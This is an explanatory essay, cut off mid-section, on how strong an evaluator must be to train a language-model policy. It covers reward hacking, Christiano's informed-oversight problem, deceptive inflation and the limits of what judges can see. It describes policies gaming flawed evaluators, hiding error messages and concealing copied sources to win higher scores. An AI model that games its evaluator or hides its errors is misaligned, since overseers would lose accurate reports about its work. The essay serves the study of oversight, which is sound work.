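# What makes an evaluator stronger than the policy it trains

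## Evaluators, policies and five kinds of advantage

In reinforcement learning for language models, the policy is the model being trained, and the evaluator is whatever scores its outputs, which can be a person, another model, a program, or a combination. The policy learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly, even if that is bad work. For this reason, people often say that an evaluator must be stronger than the policy it trains. "Stronger" can mean at least five things, and an evaluator may be ahead of the policy in one of them and far behind in the rest. For example, developers have trained very capable mathematical models using programs that have no mathematical skill and only compare a final number with an answer key.

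### How scores train a policy

In each round of training, the policy produces several outputs for one question, the evaluator scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the better-scored outputs more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe this as moving probability among outputs that the model could already produce. The policy doesn't need to be shown a good answer, but it has to produce one itself, and the evaluator has to give that answer a better score than the others.

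The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details for one real system. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reports, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The training algorithm then compared each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *APR* (2026), which calls this kind of group comparison the mainstream approach, reports that some later methods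 discard such groups and keep sampling.

The formula does not check whether the answer key is correct. If the key held the wrong number and the 12 wrong answers matched it, each of them would get +0.58, each of the 4 right answers would get −1.73, and training would run as smoothly as before.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with this procedure took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, and involved scoring about 5.3 million answers, so the resources needed to score each answer matter a good deal. The training objective also penalized the distance between the policy and a reference copy of it. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without setting a fixed limit on it.

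Besides programs, two kinds of evaluator come up often. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, such as "answer A is better" or "7 out of 10". A reward model outputs a single number. It is trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs labeled with which one a person or another model preferred.

All of these are stand-ins for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one function for the true quality of an output and another for the evaluator's score. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits the gap between them, so that the policy's reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. For example, a policy that answers accounting questions might learn to sound confident and cite standards, because a judge scores such answers well, without getting better at accounting. *Revisiting scaling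 laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the related term "overoptimization" more narrowly, only for cases where more reward strictly lowers true quality.

A gold evaluator is a stronger evaluator that researchers keep out of training and use to measure whether the policy has really improved. The reward can't show this, because it also rises when the policy is reward hacking. Human ratings could, but researchers need a great many of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels and then supplied the reward, while the gold model was used only to measure the result. The gold score rose at first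 and later fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the others because it stands in for human preferences, which are too complex for a small network to capture.

The gold evaluator is still only a stand-in for human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to determine which story was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen before. Nobody knows how well it would agree with readers about stories written by a policy after hundreds of updates, and the paper does not claim that it measures quality as humans judge it.

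### Where the demand for a stronger evaluator comes from

The worry about weak evaluators is older than language-model judges. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed approval-directed agents. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win.

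Christiano saw several benefits in this. Nobody has to write down a goal for the whole future of the world, Hugh can correct Arthur's design by approving of corrections, and if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes lax rather than hostile. The drawback is that an action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so Arthur's decisions are no better than the weaker of the two allows.

The more relevant drawback here is that an overseer who can be fooled is a flaw in the agent's goal itself, because an approval-directed agent has no goal apart from the overseer's rating. If an action would trick Hugh into giving it full marks, it is the best action available by Arthur's own criterion. For an agent with a separate goal, such as winning at chess, a gullible overseer is instead a faulty safety device. One objector argued that, in the extreme case, if a simulated Hugh were shown a description of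 every possible course of action, he would give the highest rating to a description that brainwashes him.

This is why Hugh needs to be smarter than whatever generates the actions. Christiano's plan was to start with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer, then scale up both together so that the overseer stays smarter than the agent. This helps, but even a fairly unintelligent process will find Hugh's mistakes if it searches long enough, so the amount of search matters as well as the difference in ability.

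An overseer can also go wrong without being foolish. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh knows everything relevant, but his ratings don't reflect that a collapse is far worse than a needless detour.

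A policy in training need not predict anybody's rating in this way. But the updates favour whatever scored well, whether or not it deserved to, so the evaluator's errors affect what the policy learns much as Hugh's errors affect what Arthur does. *Informed oversight* points out that an overseer can be smarter than the agent and still struggle to reward it correctly, so what "smarter" would have to mean is less clear than it looks.

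### Five advantages and their units

Size is the easiest advantage to state. It is measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, usually in billions. Raychev and colleagues used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion, all from the Qwen3 family, so that a judge could be smaller or larger than the policy it trained. Parameter counts are most informative within a family and are misleading across families and years, because a recent small model can beat an old large one.

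Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the evaluator, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the model's number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on. Two models of equal size can therefore differ greatly in training compute. The purpose of the training also matters. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 60% of pairs before it had any training as a judge and on 83.2% afterwards, with no extra parameters.

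Inference compute is the computation used to reach one verdict. It can be measured in tokens or, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, in FLOP. An evaluator can use more by reasoning longer before its verdict, or by giving several verdicts and taking a vote. A developer pays for size and training once, but pays for inference compute again with each of the millions of answers scored.

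Task skill is how well the evaluator would do if it had to produce the output itself. It is most naturally measured by the percentage of questions the evaluator answers correctly or, where there are no correct answers, by a rating from head-to-head comparisons, such as the Elo ratings used in chess. Skill comes largely from size, training and thinking time, which is presumably why people often treat size as a proxy for it. But skill varies by subject, and a large general model may be worse at lease accounting than a small one with the right training. An evaluator may also be better at doing a task than at judging it, or the reverse.

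Privileged information is anything relevant to the verdict that the evaluator can see or use but the policy could not when it produced the output, or that can be found only by looking inside the policy. It has no natural unit. In theory one could count bits, and Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, comes close. The agents in that study handled requests from airline and retail customers. One evaluator was a simple rule that knew a single bit about each task, whether it called for a change to the database, and compared this with whether a change took place. But the number of bits is a poor measure of usefulness, since one bit of the right kind can be more useful than a thousand pages. A more practical measure is how much the same evaluator's accuracy changes when it has the information. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) made such comparisons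 for models that grade proofs, and found that a better model and a marking scheme each helped separately.

Privileged information takes four main forms, and they work quite differently.

- Reference answers and rubrics. A reference answer is a trusted answer to the question, which the evaluator can compare with the policy's. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written for one question, that the evaluator checks one by one. Either can turn a problem of expertise into something nearer to a problem of reading.
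- Source documents, such as the contract or the ledger that an answer is about. These are privileged only if the policy did not have them too. When both have the same contract in front of them, the evaluator gains nothing over the policy from it.
- Tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a compiler. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* describes running the policy's code against a set of test cases. Again the advantage depends on what the policy could do: a search engine that both can use gives the evaluator no lead.
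- Internal activations, the numbers that the policy's network computes on the way to an output. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, can look there for patterns that have gone along with, say, false statements.

Unlike the other advantages, activations carry information about the policy rather than about the question. They also require access that not everybody has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which is limited to querying a model and seeing its outputs, from white-box access, which includes its activations in full, with partial "grey-box" arrangements in between. A developer has white-box access to its own policy, but an outside evaluator usually has to negotiate for it.

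### Four evaluators and one accounting question

An example shows how these advantages differ. A company sells a customer a two-year licence for software that runs on the customer's own computers, together with two years of support, for $240,000. Sold separately, the licence would cost $180,000 and the support $60,000. Both begin on 1 October. How much revenue should the company record by 31 December?

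The policy's answer is $30,000, with a fluent explanation. It spreads the whole price evenly over 24 months and counts three months' worth. The right answer is $187,500. The customer can use the software from the first day, so the company records the licence revenue at once and spreads only the support revenue, which adds $7,500 for the three months.

Suppose the policy has 70 billion parameters, the larger judge 400 billion and each small judge 8 billion, and each was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The policy writes 1,000 tokens per answer and the judges 1,000 per verdict, except for the small judge whose reasoning is fifty times longer, which writes 50,000. The rules of thumb above then give the following.

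| | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer or verdict (FLOP) | Task skill | Privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 70 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Gets this question wrong | – |
| Larger judge | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | Probably higher than the policy's | None |
| Small judge, thinking fifty times longer | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | Lower at equal length, uncertain at fifty times the length | None |
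| Small judge with an expert's answer | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Lower | The reference answer |
| Small probe | About 8,000 | Negligible | Negligible | None: it cannot answer questions | The policy's activations |

The larger judge has every advantage over the policy except information. It will catch the mistake if it knows the rule about licences. But if it learned from similar text and shares the policy's misconception, it will accept a clearly explained wrong answer.

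The small judge with time to think uses the same amount of compute on its verdict as the larger judge, because it is fifty times smaller and writes fifty times more. It can redo the arithmetic, try other readings of the contract and look for contradictions, but it cannot easily work out an accounting rule that it never learned.

The small judge with the expert's answer only has to notice that $30,000 is not $187,500, so it would catch this error even if it knew nothing about revenue. But it depends entirely on the expert, and it may give full marks to a correct number reached by nonsensical reasoning. The example is also easy for this judge because the answer is a single number. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) notes that financial outputs are often open-ended and hard to compare with one reference, and that a system can do well on tone and fluency while getting the facts wrong.

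The probe has no access to the question, but it might still flag the answer if the policy's activations resemble those that accompanied false statements in the probe's training data. That could happen if the policy in some sense represents the right rule but gives the wrong answer anyway. If the policy doesn't represent the rule at all, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect.

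One evaluator is clearly stronger than another if it is at least as well off in all five respects and better off in at least one. By this definition, the small judge is stronger with the expert's answer than without it, and a 400-billion-parameter judge with the answer would be stronger than either. But the larger judge without the answer and the small judge with it cannot be ranked, because each has something the other lacks. The same is true of an evaluator with a reference answer and one with a view of the activations. Mathematicians call an ordering in which some pairs cannot be ranked a partial ordering. Evaluators often cannot be ranked against the policy either, because three of the four in the table are ahead of it in some respects and behind it in others.

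Even where there is an order, it ranks resources, and better resources do not always produce better verdicts. In the customer-service study, Im found that giving the strongest judge the company's policy document made it catch every forbidden database change but also mark most of the correct conversations as failures.

### What makes an evaluator adequate

An evaluator of any rank is adequate for training if its reward keeps improving true quality on the outputs the policy can reach until training ends. More formally, an evaluator is adequate up to step T if, at every step before T, the updates that raise the policy's average score also raise its average true quality.

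An adequate evaluator doesn't have to be perfect. It can be worse than the policy at the task, and it can be wildly wrong about outputs that the policy never produces. But an evaluator that is right almost everywhere may still be inadequate if the policy can learn to produce the outputs it misjudges. Adequacy always depends on the policy, the task and the length of training. For example, an evaluator may be adequate for a thousand steps but not for ten thousand.

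What a policy can learn depends partly on where it starts. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that practically never produced it earned no reward and so learned nothing, but partial credit for near misses could lead a model to the quotation. Outputs that exploit an evaluator's mistakes should behave similarly, though this is an inference from the mechanism and the experiment did not test it. Training may not find a trick that the policy would almost never produce, but if the evaluator scores half of the trick slightly higher, training can lead the policy from there to the full trick.

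This is also why accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to adequacy. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to approve every answer that cites an impressive but irrelevant accounting standard, and such answers make up 1% of the policy's output at the start. The judge is 99% accurate on a fixed sample of that output. Now suppose each round of training doubles the odds of these answers, because they always pass and honest attempts at hard questions often fail. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to about 1,024:99, so the irrelevant citation appears in 91% of answers and the judge is only about 9% accurate on what the policy now writes. The judge has not changed, so it would still score 99% on the original sample.

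Real training is messier, and a penalty on distance from the reference would slow this down. But the difference between scoring a fixed set and scoring a policy that adapts to the scores also appears in practice. Raychev and colleagues tested the same judges in both roles. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of story pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained policies to a higher peak rating from the same gold evaluator.

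## Theory: knowing more and being smarter

An evaluator's mistakes do harm in training only if the policy learns to exploit them. One way to prevent this is to use an evaluator that knows everything the policy knows, so that the policy has no private knowledge it could use to find a mistake. In 2016 Paul Christiano described an idealized case in which this is enough. Real evaluators fall short of the ideal even when they are smarter than the policy, and most of the theory since then is about why. Texts in this tradition call the policy the agent and the evaluator the overseer.

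### An overseer that knows all that the agent knows

Christiano's February 2016 post *Adequate oversight* models the agent and the overseer as perfect Bayesians. A perfect Bayesian assigns a probability to every way the world could be, updates correctly on evidence and never overlooks a consequence of what it knows. Its evidence divides the possible worlds into cells, and two worlds share a cell if it can't tell them apart using that evidence. In this model, the overseer knows more than the agent if each of the overseer's cells lies wholly inside one of the agent's. The overseer can then draw every distinction the agent can, and some others.

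An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest expected approval. Here, the overseer's approval is its honest estimate of the action's value. Suppose the agent must choose a road for a delivery. It may or may not snow, and there may or may not be roadworks on the coast road, so there are four equally likely worlds. The true value of each choice, out of 10, is as follows.

| World | Coast road | Mountain road |
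|---|---|---|
| Snow, roadworks | 4 | 0 |
| Snow, no roadworks | 8 | 0 |
| Dry, roadworks | 4 | 10 |
| Dry, no roadworks | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The agent knows nothing about the weather or the roadworks. The overseer has seen the weather report but doesn't know about the roadworks. If it is snowing, the overseer rates the coast road 6 and the mountain road 0. If it is dry, the ratings are 6 and 10. The agent doesn't know which ratings it will get, so it expects 6 for the coast road and 5 for the mountain road. These equal the average true values, so an agent seeking approval makes the same choice as one pursuing the true goal.

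This is no accident of the numbers. In general,

expected approval = sum over the overseer's cells of (agent's probability of the cell × overseer's average value within the cell)

Each cell lies inside what the agent considers possible. If the agent and the overseer started from the same probabilities, multiplying the agent's probability of a cell by the overseer's probability of a world within it gives the agent's probability of that world. The sum is therefore the agent's expectation of the true value, a result known as the law of total expectation.

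The result guarantees that the agent has no reason to do something it expects to be worse merely because the overseer will like it. It doesn't give the agent the overseer's knowledge, so on a dry day the agent still takes the coast road, even though the overseer knows the mountain road is better.

If the agent and the overseer started from different probabilities, the sum becomes a hybrid expectation that uses the agent's probabilities for which cell is the real one and the overseer's probabilities within each cell. Suppose the overseer thinks roadworks are 90% likely, while the agent puts them at 50%. The overseer now rates the coast road 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 in any weather. The agent combines its own odds of snow with the overseer's odds of roadworks and expects approval of 4.4 for the coast road and 5 for the mountain road, so it goes over the mountain. This choice loses one point by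 the agent's own beliefs, but gains 0.6 if the overseer is right about the roadworks.

If the disagreement inside the cells never changes the expected value of any action by more than d, then the agent's choice is at most 2d worse, by its own beliefs, than the best it could have made. In the example d is 1.6, so the loss can be at most 3.2, and it is actually 1. In this sense, an agent that maximizes approval does nearly as well as one that maximizes the true goal.

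The guarantee depends heavily on the cells being nested. Suppose the agent learns that there are roadworks, while the overseer knows only the weather and again thinks roadworks are 50% likely. The agent now knows that the coast road is worth 4 and expects the mountain road to be worth 5. But it takes the coast road, because it expects the overseer's approval of that road to be 6. The overseer still reasons perfectly and knows the weather, which the agent doesn't. But because the agent knows one relevant fact that the overseer doesn't, the road with the higher expected approval is no longer the one with the higher expected value.

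### When the policy sees more than the evaluator

In the opposite arrangement, the policy sees everything and the evaluator sees only part. This is common when a policy works with files and tools that a person can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this arrangement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's choices between outputs train the reward model. It assumes that people form a belief about what happened from the part they can see, and tend to prefer whatever looks better under that belief. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited comparisons, the policy that scores highest on the learned reward is the one whose work looks best to people.

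In the main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. A person who sees neither an error nor any new software may think it 90% likely that the assistant did nothing. The person then rates this log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, above the −1 for a visible error. Hiding the error raises the rating by 0.8 but lowers the true value by 1.

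Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also define overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true reward to make good work look good, for example by filling the log with needless detail. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the person sees, a policy that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true reward must show at least one of these faults. The proof generously assumes that evaluators are consistent and follow their beliefs.

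An ideal evaluator could avoid the problem by knowing the policy. If the person knew that this assistant always attempts the installation and always hides its errors, they would value a log without errors or new software at −2, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal Bayesian who knew the exact policy and how the environment works could give correct feedback without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, and training makes it even less realistic because the policy changes with every update. A more practical remedy is to model what the person could not see and correct the learned reward for it. Even if the developer knows the person's beliefs exactly, this recovers the true values in some cases but in others leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback can remove.

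### Why a smarter overseer can miss what the agent found

Unlike perfect Bayesians, real reasoners don't notice everything that follows from what they know. This hurts the overseer more than the agent because the agent picks the action. The overseer has to judge that action, and the agent may have picked it because of an argument that the overseer, however capable, has not come across.

Christiano's example is an agent whose task is to produce original art. The overseer sees a painting but can't tell whether it is original without knowing which other works it drew on. Suppose there are a million paintings in the world, and the agent has studied 1,000 of them while the overseer has studied 100,000. If the two sets are independent and the agent copies a random painting from its set, there is only a 10% chance that the overseer has seen the source. To be sure of catching the copy, the overseer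 would have to search all million paintings, while the agent needed only one. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point about stories, where detecting plagiarism can require searching through far more text than committing it does.

This is the informed oversight problem of how an overseer can learn everything the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good. *Informed oversight* argues that, to succeed, the overseer's rating must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent can't predict the rating's errors. The rating can be inaccurate as long as the agent can't tell in which direction. The art example fails this condition because the agent knows the overseer will overrate the copy.

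In discussion of the problem, Christiano argued that if the overseer gives a low rating to anything it doesn't understand, its agent will lose to agents without that restriction, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent trained on a great deal of data picks up regularities that nobody has written down, and the overseer may be unable to reconstruct them even from the same data. The actions the overseer understands also don't form a clean class, because it foresees only some of the consequences of any action.

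MIRI suggests training the agent to produce a report along with its action, to help the overseer evaluate the action. This works well when a good action has a short proof. One example in *Informed oversight* uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The agent must output a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. An overseer who sees only the string has no good way to check it. If the rest of the input is 100 binary digits long, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. But if the agent reveals the input in its report, the overseer can check it at once.

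If a string is good only when no short input of that kind produces it, an honest agent has no short proof of goodness to reveal, and a dishonest agent won't volunteer the proof of badness. Originality in art is similar, because a painter can't prove that a painting has no source, but revealing a source would prove that it isn't original. A commenter on *Informed oversight* therefore restated the problem as how to elicit the negative arguments.

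Rewarding explanations doesn't reliably elicit them. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers an agent that maximizes the sum of the overseer's evaluation and a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose a copied painting scores 9 if the agent hides the source and 2 if it names the source, while an original painting scores 6. Naming the source earns a bonus of 5 for informativeness, and the original earns only 1 because there is little to explain. The totals are 9 for copying and hiding the source, 7 for copying and naming it, and 7 for the original, so the agent copies and hides the source. If the developer doubles the bonuses, the totals become 9, 12 and 8, and the agent copies and names the source to collect the larger bonus. With these numbers, no size of bonus makes the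 original painting the best choice.

### Seeing how the agent thinks

Christiano was hopeful mainly because the overseer can be smarter than the agent and can have some access to the agent's thinking. He meant these two advantages to work together. The agent has an advantage of its own because it chooses one line of attack, while the overseer has to guard against all of them. But if the overseer can see which one the agent chooses, it can use all its greater ability to examine that one. In the art example, an agent that looks up other paintings in an external memory leaves a record that the overseer can check. If the agent has memorized the paintings in its parameters, the overseer needs some other way to find out which one it used, and Christiano knew of no general method for doing this.

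A commenter objected that this assumes the agent is looking for flaws, when the training process may find them instead. An agent might be thinking about something unrelated to deception in a way that happens to trigger a mistake in the overseer's evaluation. Training then reinforces that way of thinking because it scored well. An overseer who watches the agent think will find no attack, because the agent isn't planning one.

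One reply to the commenter was that the overseer could inspect successive versions of the agent during training, find the point at which a flaw began to benefit the agent, and retrain from just before it. The overseer wouldn't need to be certain it had found a flaw, since doubt would be reason enough to retrain the agent to be easier to understand. Another reply was that many of the most likely attacks rely on something the agent knows and the overseer doesn't, and informed oversight would remove that advantage. The respondent also expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the agent and to change the agent slowly and continuously.

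The commenter still objected that a stupid process with enough computing power will eventually find every flaw, that ruling out one class of attack leaves the others, and that future training methods may change abruptly. The respondent conceded that what the inspection would consist of was still a very open question.

For reinforcement learning as developers practise it now, the objection seems right, because the policy doesn't have to know why an answer scored well. The judge that favours answers citing irrelevant accounting standards fails in this way, without any scheming by the policy. Because the change is gradual, an inspector has a chance to catch it. Halfway through the ten rounds of that example, the irrelevant citation appears in 24% of answers, so someone who read a sample then would probably notice it. But that person has to recognize that the citation is irrelevant, which the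 judge cannot do. Inspection therefore needs some ability or information that the evaluator used in training lacks.

Christiano later tried to define what it would take for an overseer to be better informed than any given computation. *Towards formalizing universality* rejects the obvious definition, that the overseer's beliefs are more accurate on every question. Nobody could meet it, because even learning a true fact moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. His alternative relies on trust from an outside point of view. One set of beliefs dominates another if an observer who is told anything about both always expects the truth to be where the first set puts it. In symbols, with 𝔼 for the observer's expectation, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets of beliefs, X for any bounded quantity and Φ for any suitably simple fact about the two sets:

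𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

An overseer passes the test if an observer who knows both its estimate and the agent's adopts the overseer's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a painting is a copy at 20% and the agent puts it at 95%. To pass, the overseer would need the observer to say 20%, but no sensible observer would, because the agent knows what it copied. An overseer that passed the test could safely set rewards. If the agent preferred one action to another because the overseer rated it higher, the observer would also expect that action to be better, because the observer trusts the overseer over the agent.

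This is a demanding standard. If the agent uses a rule of thumb that has a good record but that nobody understands, the observer will trust the rule, so the overseer has to know what the rule implies. The definition also guarantees only that the observer doesn't *expect* the overseer to be fooled. Christiano acknowledges that someone who selects among many computations may find one that does fool it. He therefore requires the overseer to dominate the whole process, including the selection. In training, the overseer would have to be better informed than the entire run that produced the policy, and nobody has shown how to build such an overseer.

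### What a judge's input allows

The same idea of dividing possible worlds into cells gives a limit on what any judge can do, however capable it is. Information theorists call it the data-processing inequality. In plain words, processing a message can't add information about its subject. If t is any way of processing a message X, and Y is the thing one wants to know, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A judge's verdict is the result of processing its input, so no skill on the judge's part recovers a distinction that the input doesn't carry.

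Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turn this into a condition on what a judge must be shown. Let w be everything an output was supposed to respect, such as a source document, let y be the output, and let a(y, w) be whether y is acceptable given w. Let h(w) be the part of w that the judge sees. Then h(w) is sufficient if h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y. In other words, two situations may look the same to the judge only if every output deserves the same verdict in both.

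In the paper's example, a system was asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information to determine the cost. That answer is right if the passages contain no cost information but wrong if they give a price per square foot. A judge who sees only the answer has to give the same verdict in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. If the passages leave out cost information nine times out of ten, a judge who always approves is right 90% of the time. But a policy trained on those verdicts could learn to give this answer every time without reading the passages.

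The condition also implies that a judge doesn't have to see everything, because situations that deserve the same verdicts can share a cell without making the judge less accurate. In the software contract example, the judge needs only the correct revenue figure, $187,500, to check the policy's figure. It needs more to check the explanation. A contract with a $150,000 licence and $300,000 of support would also give $187,500, so the reference answer puts both contracts in the same cell, even though an explanation that is right for one would be wrong for the other.

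The inequality is easy to overstate, because a judge draws on its training as well as its prompt. A large model may know roughly what a second floor costs or how to account for a licence, but it can't know from training what is in a particular contract or passage that it never saw. Kumar and colleagues call this background knowledge a partial and unreliable second channel. They show that a judge without the source faces a limit, but they can't say where it lies because they did not estimate any of the quantities in the inequality.

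There is a limit in the other direction too, because information is useless to a judge that can't interpret it. In ordinary information theory an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. No real reader benefits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use:

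usable information = (lowest average error without X) − (lowest average error with X)

Both errors are the lowest that any method in V can achieve, and measuring them by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth gives the result in bits. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, so a judge with no other information has one bit of uncertainty about each. If a plain reference answer lets the judge give 90% probability to one verdict, and that verdict is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the reference provides 0.53 bits of usable information. The same reference in encrypted form provides the judge with almost none.

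By this measure, computation can create usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out creating information in the ordinary sense. Decryption is the clearest example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also starts from the observation that the classical theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and it proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data. An expert's reference answer often works like a decrypted message. If a judge already has the contract and the accounting rules, the answer adds no information in the classical sense, because it follows from them. But a small judge may be unable to derive the answer, so it benefits from the expert having done so. A judge that thinks for longer is trying to derive the answer itself.

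Under Xu and colleagues' definition, usable information is never negative, because they require that the observer be able to ignore what it is given and assume that it uses the best method available. Real judges may not meet these conditions, so extra material can mislead them, as the policy document did in Im's customer-service study.

The limit applies especially to evaluating an agent by watching it think. A policy's activations carry whatever the policy has worked out about its own answer, so in the classical sense an evaluator with access to them has all of that information. But the evaluator can't use it without a probe or some other way to read the activations. *Informed oversight* notes that an overseer who sees the agent's thoughts must also understand something about how the agent's mind works. A judge may not even make full use of the information in its own activations. *Opening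 LLM Judges* (2026) examined 50 judges on eight benchmarks and found that predictions recovered from a judge's activations consistently beat the verdict it gave.

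## Theory: how accurate an evaluator must be to train a policy

Many tasks don't need an overseer as well informed as the one Christiano tried to define. If a good answer is easy to recognize, an evaluator can score it correctly without being able to find it. Even an evaluator that often makes mistakes can train a policy well, provided the policy can't learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

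Suppose a policy has to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051. A person working by hand might try twenty or so divisors before reaching 83 × 97, but can check that answer with one multiplication. For a 20-digit number that is the product of two 10-digit primes, trying one divisor after another can take billions of divisions. Faster methods exist, but the check is still a single multiplication, so a program of a few lines can score a policy that factors numbers better than any person. The program must reject answers like 1 × 8,051, or the policy could earn full marks on every number without factoring anything.

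Practical problems can also have answers that are easier to check than to find. The Hindu's *IIT Bombay faculty takes a shot at a long-standing problem* gives the example of allocating 100 hospital beds among 250 patients, subject to rules about need and distance. Drawing up an acceptable list may be daunting, but a computer can quickly check a proposed one. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. A developer needs only a quick check for the task at hand, not an answer to the general question. But even when a computer can quickly confirm that a list is acceptable, there may be no short proof that no acceptable list exists.

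Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for a small program, Lean's kernel, to check every step. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It states that additions and multiplications can't compute the permanent of a matrix in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Both companies supplied Lean versions, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). None of these checkers could have found the proof, so a policy can outgrow every human expert and still get correct scores from a program with no mathematical insight.

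Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Anthropic makes this distinction in its own documentation, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A translation into Lean can contain errors that are easy to miss. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "For every natural number n, (n − 1) + 1 = n" looks obviously true but is false in Lean, because at n = 0 the left side equals 1.

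Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such defects in 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automated checkers produced 4,833 findings, though the versions overlap. Most findings are warnings that a human must review, but 398 came with a mechanical certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample.

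In training, a false statement would do little harm beyond wasting computation, because every attempt at it fails and the policy has no differences between attempts to learn from. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they make any statement provable. An early version of one problem had such assumptions, and a trivial proof solved it. A policy that met many such problems might learn to look for contradictions instead of doing the mathematics, though the audit did not test this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear complete when the kernel had not checked it. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, were affected by this bug.

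### Random errors

Most evaluators are less reliable than Lean. Suppose correct outputs pass with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, whatever else is true of them. If a share p of the policy's outputs is correct, then

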